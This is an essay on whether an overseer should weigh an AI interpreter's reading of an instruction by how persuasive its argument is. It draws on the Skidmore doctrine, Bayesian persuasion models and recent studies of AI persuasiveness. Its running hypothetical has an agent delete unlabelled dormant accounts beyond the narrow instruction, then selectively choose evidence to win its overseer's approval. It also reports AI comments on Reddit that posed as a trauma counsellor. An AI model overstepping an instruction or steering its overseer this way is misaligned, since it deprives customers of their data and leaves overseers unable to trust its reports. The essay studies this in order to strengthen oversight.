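# Persuasiveness as a test of trust when an AI interpreter out-argues its overseer

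## What does it mean to weigh an interpretation by its power to persuade?

In United States administrative law, Skidmore weight is the respect a court may give a government agency's reading of a statute according to the reading's "power to persuade." That power depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned, and whether it has held the same view over time. The court does not have to follow the agency. The rule dates from 1944 and has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court abolished a stronger form of deference that had overshadowed it for forty years.

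A similar question arises about AI systems, because people give them instructions and rules in ordinary language. That language is often ambiguous, so a system has to settle on one reading to act on. If the system can explain its choice, its supervisor could treat the explanation roughly as a court treats an agency's, accepting the reading if the argument is persuasive and rejecting it if not. Whether that rule is safe depends on how well the supervisor judges arguments compared with how well the system makes them.

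### The Skidmore formula and Loper Bright

The rule takes its name from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a dispute about overtime pay. Seven employees of a packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, worked day shifts and had agreed to spend three and a half to four nights a week in or near the company's fire hall in case an alarm went off. Alarms were rare, and no fire broke out in the period at issue. The men could sleep, play pool or dominoes, or listen to the radio. They sued for about $77,000, arguing that this waiting was working time under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and lost in the lower courts.

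Congress had left such questions to the courts, but it had also created an Administrator to enforce the Act, and he had published a bulletin on on-call work. In this case he took a position between the two sides, arguing that the men's sleeping and eating time should not count but the rest of their on-call time should. No statute set out how the Court should treat his view. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, noted that the Administrator had not reached it through a hearing with opposing parties and that it bound nobody. Jackson wrote that it still deserved respect because it rested on more specialised experience and wider investigation than a court is likely to have in a single case.

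How much respect an agency's interpretation deserved would vary from case to case. Jackson listed the thoroughness of the agency's consideration, the validity of its reasoning and its consistency with what the agency had said before and since, then left the list open with "all those factors which give it power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The Court sent the case back instead of working out the men's hours itself, because the trial court had started from the mistaken idea that waiting cannot be work.

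In 1984, *Chevron* displaced *Skidmore* with a stronger rule. A court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the court would have read the statute differently. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". According to the majority, every statute has a single best meaning, and the court must find it rather than accept a reading that is merely reasonable.

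Courts may still "seek aid" from the officials who carry out a statute, and the majority quoted the Skidmore formula with approval. The majority thought an agency's view most useful when the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has held it since, or when the view rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

Lawyers disagree about how much of Skidmore still applies after this. Zaic (2026), in *The Skidmore Compromise*, describes two main positions. On the sliding-scale model, an agency's reading gains weight as more of Jackson's factors count in its favour. On the independent-judgment model, courts treat the agency's reading like any other litigant's argument. Zaic rejects both and would use the agency's reading only to break a tie, when a court has tried every other method and still finds two readings equally good. An administrative law professor quoted in Bloomberg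 Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* expected that settling the question would take several more years and probably another Supreme Court decision or two.

### Evidentiary and institutional weight

*Against Deferential Skidmore* (McGinnis and Pillari, 2026) separates two things a court might mean by "weight". Institutional weight is the extra credit a reading gets because an agency offers it. Evidentiary weight is the credit it gets for its reasons, sources and arguments, to the extent that they would persuade no matter who offered them. Under what the paper calls deferential Skidmore, the agency receives institutional weight, so the government begins the case with an advantage. Under educational Skidmore, the agency receives only evidentiary weight. The court learns from its submission as it would from a learned treatise or an outside expert's brief, but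 makes the decision itself.

The difference can decide cases. According to McGinnis and Pillari, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has accepted an immigration board's reading as worthy of respect because of its thoroughness, its consistency and the board's relative expertise, without first deciding that it was the best reading. The Fifth Circuit has reasoned that the best reading doesn't need deference and that any other reading doesn't deserve it.

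McGinnis and Pillari hold that only the educational version is lawful. Much of their case rests on the wording of the Administrative Procedure Act and on fairness between the government and other litigants, which don't apply to AI. But their argument about how knowledge passes from an expert to a non-expert does apply. Before an agency adopts a reading, its experts have to explain their reasons to the head of the agency, and McGinnis and Pillari argue that whatever the experts can explain to a political appointee, they can explain to a court. The court can also consult technical dictionaries, appoint its own expert or listen to the other side's. McGinnis and Pillari report that they needed only two internet searches to settle an example from the dissent in *Loper Bright*, whether an "alpha amino acid polymer" is a protein.

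That case is easy because a textbook definition was enough. The assumption is harder to defend when the explanation is long and the reader cannot tell a sound step from an unsound one. Here the deferential version has an advantage that its critics describe but do not count in its favour. A court that gives institutional weight can rely on proxies it can check without mastering the chemistry, such as how thoroughly the agency investigated.

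The educational version gives them up, except where the thoroughness shows in the argument itself. McGinnis and Pillari keep the old practice of crediting interpretations that date from a statute's enactment or have long held steady, but they justify it by timing, not expertise. Otherwise the test relies only on a reader judging an argument. Sound interpretations will tend to prevail if the reader judges well, but the test has no other way to catch the reader's mistakes.

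### An AI interpreter and its overseer

Suppose a manager at a software company tells an AI agent, a language model that can act on the company's systems as well as write text, to "clear out the test accounts before Friday's demo". The agent finds some accounts labelled as tests and others that are unlabelled and dormant. It decides to delete both groups and writes a memo defending that choice. It argues that staff often forget to label test accounts, and that the dormant accounts look like tests of that kind. It also argues that the purpose of the instruction is a tidy screen on Friday, and that a narrow reading would leave most of the clutter in place. The agent may be right, but some of the dormant accounts may belong to customers who have been away for a few months and expect to find their records when they return.

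The interpreter is the AI system that decides what an instruction or rule requires and gives reasons for its reading. The overseer reviews that reading and decides whether to accept it. The overseer is usually a person but could be a weaker AI system. Under the persuasion test, a reading gets weight in proportion to how persuasive its supporting argument is to the overseer.

This applies educational Skidmore to a new setting. An overseer gives the agent's interpretation institutional weight if she approves the wider deletion because the agent is the most capable model on the market, but evidentiary weight if she approves it because the memo lists the dormant accounts and shows that the company's own testing tool created each of them. Jackson's other factors, such as thoroughness and consistency, could also apply to an AI system, but they raise their own difficulties.

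The persuasion test is attractive as a middle course between two other arrangements. Under a rule like *Chevron*, the agent could act on any reasonable reading, and deleting the dormant accounts might well pass as reasonable. If the manager instead had to settle every ambiguity personally, the company would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Under the persuasion test, a person still decides, and the agent has to give reasons that the person can question, keep on file and compare with the next memo.

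There is also a good argument for leaving institutional weight out. Oversight exists because people are unsure whether they can trust the system, and an overseer who accepts a reading because the system is capable has already assumed some of that trust. McGinnis and Pillari make a similar complaint about agencies. A legal privilege protects an agency's internal papers, so outsiders can rarely tell whether career experts or political appointees produced a reading, and a court that means to defer to expertise may be deferring to politics. An AI system can likewise be highly capable and still pursue something other than what its overseer wants.

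### Who has proposed the transfer

Applying Skidmore to AI in this way is an analogy and has no legal force. The instruction about test accounts is one sentence from one manager, whereas a statute is a public text that a legislature enacted, with centuries of interpretive practice behind it.

Nobody appears to have proposed in print that an AI interpreter should receive Skidmore weight. The nearest published proposal is *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2025). Caputo observes that agencies know more than the legislatures and courts that oversee them and may drift from their original purpose, and that people fear the same of advanced AI. He draws on several administrative law doctrines to suggest when people might hand decisions about governing AI to AI systems. For instance, an AI might work out the threshold at which a company must run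 a full safety evaluation of a new model. It would follow set procedures and give reasons, and an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the result.

Caputo, however, recommends procedural checks because they work even where a court cannot tell whether the agency decided correctly, since the court can at least confirm that the agency gave its reasons and considered the whole record. An overseer who applies the persuasion test must also decide whether the reasons are good.

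Other writers have drawn the broader parallel between law and AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as fundamentally a set of questions about interpretation that legal theory can help answer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the ambiguity of the rules developers write for AI systems, and contrasts legal interpretation, which has safeguards, with AI training, which lacks them. A proposal in Lawfare would have a developer set up a human-staffed "court" to settle disputed points in an AI's constitution, the written principles the developer wants its model to follow. A model would sift the questions users raise, and people would choose which to hear.

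### Unequal arguers

All these borrowings come from a system in which the parties argue on roughly equal terms. The terms weren't fully equal, since Jackson respected the Administrator's bulletin because the Administrator knew more about on-call work than a court would. But knowing more about a subject doesn't necessarily make someone better at arguing over what a text means. The Supreme Court in *Loper Bright* considered courts better at that than agencies, saying that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities" and that courts do. Courts also hear from opposing parties who know the subject and have every reason to point out weak steps in an agency's argument.

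The overseer of the test-accounts agent may have none of this. The agent has just searched the database, so it knows more about the accounts. It may also write better and reason faster, and nobody has argued on behalf of the absent customers. Perhaps it could have written an equally convincing memo for deleting only the labelled accounts. If so, the overseer's sense of being persuaded reflects the agent's skill and reveals little about the instruction. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes a related danger in courts' and lawyers' experiments with language models, which can produce persuasive legal prose without the reasoning that readers assume is behind it.

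Even courts sometimes give up on following an argument. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes a remark that Justice John Paul Stevens made while the Supreme Court was deliberating over the technical detail in *Chevron*: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Under *Chevron*, a confused court could defer to the agency. An overseer who can give an AI interpreter's memo only evidentiary weight should in principle give it no credit if the argument confuses them. Whether people do this when faced with a fluent and confident argument is an empirical question.

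Researchers mostly study persuasion using questions whose correct answers are independently known, so that they can count how often it leads a judge to the correct answer. They commonly use two set-ups. In consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, and a less informed judge, either a person or a model, can question it before deciding. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a less capable judge. The memo about the test accounts is closer to consultancy because the overseer hears from only one advocate, but the agent chose which answer to defend, whereas an experimenter assigns a consultant its answer.

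## When is being persuaded evidence that a reading is right?

An argument that persuades an overseer is evidence for its conclusion only if it would have been less likely to persuade her had the conclusion been wrong. Probability theory gives a formula for this, which separates how often an interpreter persuades from how much that depends on its being right.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For the manager in the test-accounts example, who has just read the agent's memo and found it persuasive, it gives:

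P(right | persuaded) = P(right) × P(persuaded | right) ÷ P(persuaded)

P means "the probability of" and the bar means "given that". An equation of the same form gives the probability that the reading is wrong:

P(wrong | persuaded) = P(wrong) × P(persuaded | wrong) ÷ P(persuaded)

Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(persuaded) and leaves the odds:

P(right | persuaded) ÷ P(wrong | persuaded) = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [P(persuaded | right) ÷ P(persuaded | wrong)]

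The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the reading is right after the memo has persuaded her. The right side is the prior odds, which she held before opening the memo, times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of being persuaded if the reading is right, divided by the chance of being persuaded if it is wrong. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the manager starts out 50% confident that a reading is right. Suppose memos of this kind persuade her 80% of the time when the reading is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Out of 200 memos, half of them defending right readings, she accepts 80 right readings and 30 wrong ones. So 80 of the 110 readings she accepts, or 73%, are right.

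A more eloquent agent might persuade her 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. She would then accept 185 of the 200 readings, and 95 of those would be right. Being persuaded would raise the probability that a reading is right only from 50% to 51%, although each memo might leave her feeling sure.

Great skill doesn't always have this effect. If an agent persuades her 99% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, being persuaded brings her confidence in the reading to 62%, and the agent's failures are very informative. Only one of the 41 memos that leave her unconvinced defends a right reading, so when the agent fails to persuade her, the probability that the reading is right drops to about 2%.

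| Persuades when right | Persuades when wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance the reading is right if she is persuaded | Chance the reading is right if she is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 73% | 22% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 62% | 2% |

An agent can therefore be very persuasive without breaking the persuasion test. If an agent persuaded the manager 99% of the time when right and still only 30% of the time when wrong, her acceptance would be stronger evidence than in any row of the table, making the reading 77% likely to be right. The test breaks when the agent persuades almost as often for wrong readings as for right ones. The ratio of the two rates matters more than the gap between them. An agent that persuades 15% of the time when right and 5% when wrong has a ten-point truth advantage, and being persuaded raises the manager's confidence from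 50% to 75%. With rates of 95% and 85%, the gap is the same, but her confidence rises only to 53%.

This formula is odd to apply to oneself, because it uses only the manager's verdict, even though she has read the memo and weighed its points. If she weighed arguments perfectly, she would not need the extra step, because her confidence after reading would already be correct on average. Overseers who make mistakes do need it, and they can't do it by introspection, since being persuaded of something false feels like being persuaded of something true. Someone has to count how often the overseer accepts right and wrong readings in cases with known answers. Even then, the two rates describe one overseer facing one mix of errors. They may not hold for an agent that is trying to get a wrong reading accepted, because it will try to cover the gaps that honest mistakes may leave visible in a memo.

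### Reliability is a separate matter

The 50% starting point was a convenient assumption. Suppose instead that the agent sincerely argues for whatever reading it thinks correct, and that it has been right in nine out of ten such cases. The prior odds are then 9 to 1. A memo from the eloquent agent, with rates of 95% and 90%, raises them to 9.5 to 1, so the manager's confidence goes from 90% to 90.5%. She would be sensible to accept the reading, but nearly all of her confidence comes from the agent's record. If the agent is right only one time in ten, even the informative memo, with rates of 80% and 30%, raises her confidence only from 10% to 23%, so the reading that persuaded her is still probably wrong.

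A sincere and usually correct interpreter deserves trust because it is reliable, and its eloquence does not measure reliability. This is awkward for the purely evidentiary version of the persuasion test. If a reading can earn credit only from the reasons offered for it, the manager arguably has to ignore the nine-in-ten record, even though it is her best evidence. The objection that institutional weight assumes the trustworthiness oversight is supposed to establish has much less force against a record that someone has checked.

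### Sceptical readers and rival advocates

Persuasion rates also depend on what the agent wants, what evidence it can produce and how suspiciously the overseer reads. Economists study these factors together in models where an informed party with a stake in a decision supplies evidence to the person making it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed verifiable information, which a party can withhold but cannot make up. They found that competition may be unnecessary in that setting, since a single biased advocate can be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts bear on the question and what the advocate wants.

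Suppose there are 50 dormant accounts and the agent holds a log of which ones the company's testing tool created. The manager knows that the log exists and that the agent wants to delete as many accounts as it can. If the log listed all 50, the agent would attach it to its memo, so a memo without the log implies that it lists 49 or fewer. But then an agent whose log listed 49 would also attach it, to keep the manager from assuming a lower number. The same reasoning applies to 48, and so on down. The manager ends up assuming that a missing log supports no deletions, and an agent whose log supports any does best to show it.

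An AI interpreter can defeat this at several points. The manager may not know that there is a log to ask for, because the agent has searched the database and she has not. She may also not know the agent's goals. *Strategic Argumentation*, a formal model of persuasion, includes this uncertainty. Its adviser may be honest or may have an agenda, and cannot lie but can present the facts selectively. Finally, only part of the memo consists of verifiable facts. The manager can check whether staff forget to label test accounts, but no log will settle whether a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the instruction.

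Milgrom and Roberts are less optimistic about decision-makers who lack knowledge or sophistication, for whom adding a rival advocate is not generally enough. It helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has reason to reveal what the other leaves out, and the decision-maker needs less knowledge and sophistication. In later work on competition between persuaders, Gentzkow and Kamenica say that full disclosure requires some party to want the truth known, whatever it is. If the dormant accounts belong to customers, the customers would want that known, but they are not part of the discussion. A company could assign a second AI system to argue for them, roughly as in a debate.

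Adding a second advocate can also leave a decision-maker knowing less than she would have learned from one. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that this can happen when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, because each advocate discloses less when it expects the other to disclose.

### The prosecutor and the rational court

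Suspicion has limits even for a reader who reasons perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a court that wants the right verdict and reasons flawlessly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing, for instance, which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must report the outcome in full, and the court knows how he designed the investigation and why.

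With no investigation, the court acquits everybody, since innocence is more likely. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would produce convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate one. Out of 100 defendants, it gives a guilty result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the court sees that result, it puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50%. The model assumes that the court convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely, so it convicts 60% of defendants although it knows that only 30% are guilty.

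The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, and a guilty result has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, which is just large enough to bring the odds to even. The prosecutor has made his evidence as weak as he can while still getting a conviction. The court reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, by convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. It would also have been right in 70 cases if it had acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence. Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation, even though the court reasons correctly.

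The agent in the test-accounts example could do the same thing with database queries. Suppose 30% of the dormant accounts are tests, and the agent wants to delete as many accounts as possible. It looks for a check that every test account and three in seven customer accounts pass, such as no log-in for six months, and reports every result truthfully. A manager who approves deletion whenever an account is at least as likely as not to be a test will approve deleting 60% of the dormant accounts, half of which belong to customers.

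The overseer can protect herself by requiring more certainty before she approves a deletion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's court treats a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad, but losing a customer's records is surely worse than leaving some clutter on a screen. If she insisted on being 90% sure, the same arithmetic would limit the agent to deleting a third of the accounts, and only one in ten of those would belong to a customer. To delete that many, the agent would have to find a check that is much better at telling customers' accounts from the rest, so in this case a higher standard would get the overseer better evidence.

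All of this assumes an overseer who reasons correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that with such a reader, no way of communicating would get the prosecutor more than 60%. That limit doesn't hold for an overseer who overrates a well-written memo, and who might approve every deletion.

The model also applies only if the overseer knows how the advocate chose the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a variant in which the prosecutor sees the result privately and may conceal it, as long as anything he says is verifiable. The outcomes are the same, because the court still knows which investigation he ran and can draw conclusions from what he leaves out. The manager usually doesn't know how the agent chose its evidence. She sees that an account has had no log-in for six months, but she may not know how many customers that describes. She also can't tell whether the agent tried a dozen other checks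 first and dropped the ones that didn't support its case.

### Novices and experts

In these economic models, the decision-maker can at least understand the evidence she gets. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers novices, who often can't. He asks how a novice can justifiably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to use.

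Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if a novice cannot judge its truth from her own knowledge, and exoteric if she can. Esoteric statements usually make up a large part of the argument. The novice also has trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and she may not know of the objections that another specialist would raise.

A listener can gain a reason to believe an expert's conclusion in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, she comes to believe the premises with good reason, sees that they support the conclusion, and believes it on that basis. In indirect argumentative justification, she infers from how the expert argued that the conclusion is likely to be right. For example, if one of two experts rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, she may infer that the first knows more and is therefore more likely to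 be right, even if she cannot judge any of the rebuttals herself.

Goldman is cautious about the indirect route. Quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has thought about the question before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give them. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

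McGinnis and Pillari's educational Skidmore relies on the direct route, since the court is supposed to learn from the agency's submission and then decide for itself. An overseer who means to do the same can slip into the indirect route without noticing, by accepting a memo because its writer seems to understand databases. With an AI interpreter, both steps of that inference are weak. Language models can write fluently about things they have got wrong, so fluency is poor evidence of knowledge. And when the system does know more, its knowledge makes its conclusion more likely to be true only if it is using that knowledge to find the right reading. An agent whose goal is to get rid of the accounts can use the same knowledge to defend the wrong reading.

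The manager also lacks a second expert. Goldman's novice can compare how two experts argue, but the manager has one memo and nobody to rebut it. She can question the agent, but that makes her the opponent, and running out of objections may only mean that she knows less. She is better off than Goldman's novice in one respect, because she wrote the instruction. She knows what she wanted from it, so she can reject a claim about its purpose without knowing anything about databases. An overseer applying somebody else's rule doesn't have this advantage.

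A later paper on the same problem, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), distinguishes two broad ways of deciding whom to believe when experts conflict: assessing the issue yourself, or assessing the reliability of the people testifying. It notes that Goldman and his successors chose the second because the first looked extremely unpromising, given the experts' advantage in training. The persuasion test in its evidentiary form requires the overseer to assess the issue directly.

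The experts' arguments are only one of five kinds of evidence that Goldman says a novice might use. The others are agreement from further experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records, which he thinks may be the best source. He points out that a novice can judge some track records without expert knowledge, because a statement that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A novice who finds that somebody keeps getting such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. The manager might learn in the same way if customers complain about missing records the following week.

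Goldman shows with a likelihood ratio that a second expert's agreement with a first adds evidence for a claim only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Otherwise the second expert is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first, and his agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if he agrees only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Likewise, if an overseer accepts an interpreter's wrong readings as often as its right ones, her approval adds no evidence for the customer or auditor who later relies on it, even if she sometimes rejects a reading.

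### Can an expert put the reasons into words?

Goldman assumes that much of an expert's argument will remain inaccessible to the novice. Paul Ray, a lawyer who used to run the federal office that reviews draft regulations, thinks this is mostly untrue of government agencies. His *Lover, Mystic, Bureaucrat, Judge* (2023) predates *Loper Bright* and attacks *Chevron*, but its argument is about expertise in general. He sets out four conditions for deferring to an agency because of its expertise. The agency must have some technical knowledge, the knowledge must make a better interpretation possible, the agency must have used it, and the court must neither have it nor be reasonably able to learn it. He argues that courts had looked into the earlier conditions but had assumed they could not learn whatever they didn't know.

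Ray accepts that some knowledge can't be passed on in words, such as what it is like to see red or to know one's own spouse. An agency's expertise is different because it is knowledge of how to bring about results, and an expert can in principle always describe the observations and inferences behind it. Experts still have to spend time explaining (Ray calls this the expression cost), and courts have to spend time understanding (the learning cost). He argues that courts should ask how much time this would take, counting only the knowledge that bears on the case. A doctor needs years of study, for example, but would only have to explain the small part of it that bears on one patient's diagnosis.

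Ray argues that the burden is manageable because of how agencies write rules. He imagines an official at the Environmental Protection Agency who wants to adopt the reading at issue in *Chevron*, which treats a whole industrial plant as a single source of pollution. The official has to give reasons to colleagues from other specialisms, the political appointee who runs the air office, the agency's lawyers and the head of the agency. Other departments, the White House and the Justice Department then ask for reasons too, and the agency has to answer objections from the public. Most of these people are busy generalists, as judges are. If the reading survives, Ray argues, the experts have already explained it to people like judges and can do so again in court with little extra work.

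McGinnis and Pillari take their argument about experts and political appointees from Ray but state the conclusion more strongly, writing that the expertise "must be fully communicable". Ray claims only that the costs are probably modest in important cases. He concedes that officials can pass along minor interpretations on the expert's word, because understanding them isn't worth anyone's time, and that statements issued outside formal rulemaking may get much less scrutiny. He also concedes that officials sometimes approve readings that haven't convinced them, because holding out would use up goodwill they need for other things.

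When applied to an AI interpreter, Ray's argument is weakest in its step from approval to understanding. Ray treats senior officials' approval as a good sign that the experts made their reasons clear. That holds only if the officials would have been less likely to approve unclear or unsound reasons. In an agency they probably would have been, because the reviewers have different interests and many will have to defend the rule in public. But the manager may be the only person reviewing the agent's memo, and if the agent can win her approval without making her understand, her approval is no sign that she understands.

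Ray's second argument fails for a different reason. He says that even if an agency's experts had knowledge nobody could put into words, the agency could almost never act on it, because the people who decide are hardly ever the people who know. Experts therefore have to explain what they know before it can affect the rule. With an AI interpreter, the system that knows about the accounts also chooses the reading, so things it never puts into words can affect the choice, and the memo may leave them out or give other reasons.

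An agent can also write a forty-page explanation in about a minute, which brings the expression cost close to zero, but the manager needs as long as ever to read it. In Ray's framework, too high a learning cost is a reason to defer, though not a conclusive one, since deferring has drawbacks of its own. With an AI interpreter, the overseer would then be deferring in the cases where they are least able to notice an error. Most of the readings an agent adopts in a working day are also of the minor kind that Ray sets aside, such as whether a dormant account counts as a test account, and few managers would spend an afternoon on one of those.

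## Do AI systems out-argue the people who oversee them?

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. The fullest comparison is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly at Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which AI and human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They were concerned about oversight, among other things, because an AI system with its own aims could try to persuade its auditors.

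### The persuasion experiments

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers counted only changes in ratings beyond that group's as persuasion.

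The researchers sought out people who might out-argue the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses for persuading well. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

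| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points, with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI systems moved people about 13 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. Because an average can obscure a few exceptionally persuasive people, the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best human moved people 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in those experiments.

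The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about pennies may reveal little about ordinary donations.

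### More information, faster

Hackenburg and colleagues next let 43 of the debaters learn from the systems that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which may have been chance. They trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it.

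Slowing the AI systems down and shortening their replies worked better. A debater needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The systems' checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the systems' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

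Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from supplying more information faster. An earlier, larger study of 19 models, by a team including Rand and Summerfield, also traced AI persuasiveness to the rapid use of information.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging from the coaching figures, the debaters were making only four or five checkable claims per conversation by the end, while the slowed-down AI made about 12 without being more persuasive. It is also unclear why more claims should persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the point a particular reader cares about, or that readers take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong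 case. If the last explanation is right, an overseer who thinks she is weighing reasons is partly counting them. That would be a version of Goldman's indirect route, in which a novice judges the arguer instead of the argument.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, give a reason to doubt that length itself matters much. They had AI systems argue people out of conspiracy theories and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning greatly weakened the effect, but halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference. This is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' result, because they cut the AI's messages by about four fifths and also slowed them down, while a reply half as long can still contain the most important facts. The shorter-reply group also had only 137 people, and Costello and colleagues had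 planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller loss.

In the same study, the AI was about as persuasive when it sent a single tailored message as when it held a conversation, and telling participants in advance that it would try to change their minds made little difference. An overseer may therefore be little protected by reading the agent's memo about the test accounts instead of chatting with the agent, or by knowing that the memo is meant to defend an interpretation. The evidence on single messages is mixed, though. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that in a large UK study of political topics, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages.

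Hackenburg and colleagues' participants received long replies almost instantly, which may have left them little opportunity to think of objections. The manager can put the memo down and return to it later, which removes that pressure. Their experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show how much of the AI's advantage would remain if readers took their time.

### Influence outside the laboratory

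In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of such persuasiveness in elections and propaganda campaigns, where it ought to show, and found almost none. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it described scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

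The advertising figures are weak evidence about persuasive conversation, because advertisements made with AI aren't conversations and many other things affect an election. Campaign chatbots are a closer comparison. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can text thousands of voters a day. According to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most three or four of every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli calls the persuasion experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because their subjects have already agreed to listen.

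Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments, and places current systems between the median person and the median professional. That estimate covers much more than arguing, including building relationships, capturing attention and shifting the views of whole populations, so a system could be mediocre at those things and still write a better memo than anyone in the office.

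Linch also gives a counterexample. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users did, though they sometimes lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. In a test by OpenAI, paid raters had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The Zurich study therefore found strong AI persuasion outside the laboratory, among people who had invited it.

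*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people, provides the clearest evidence that AI persuasion depends on people listening. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation.

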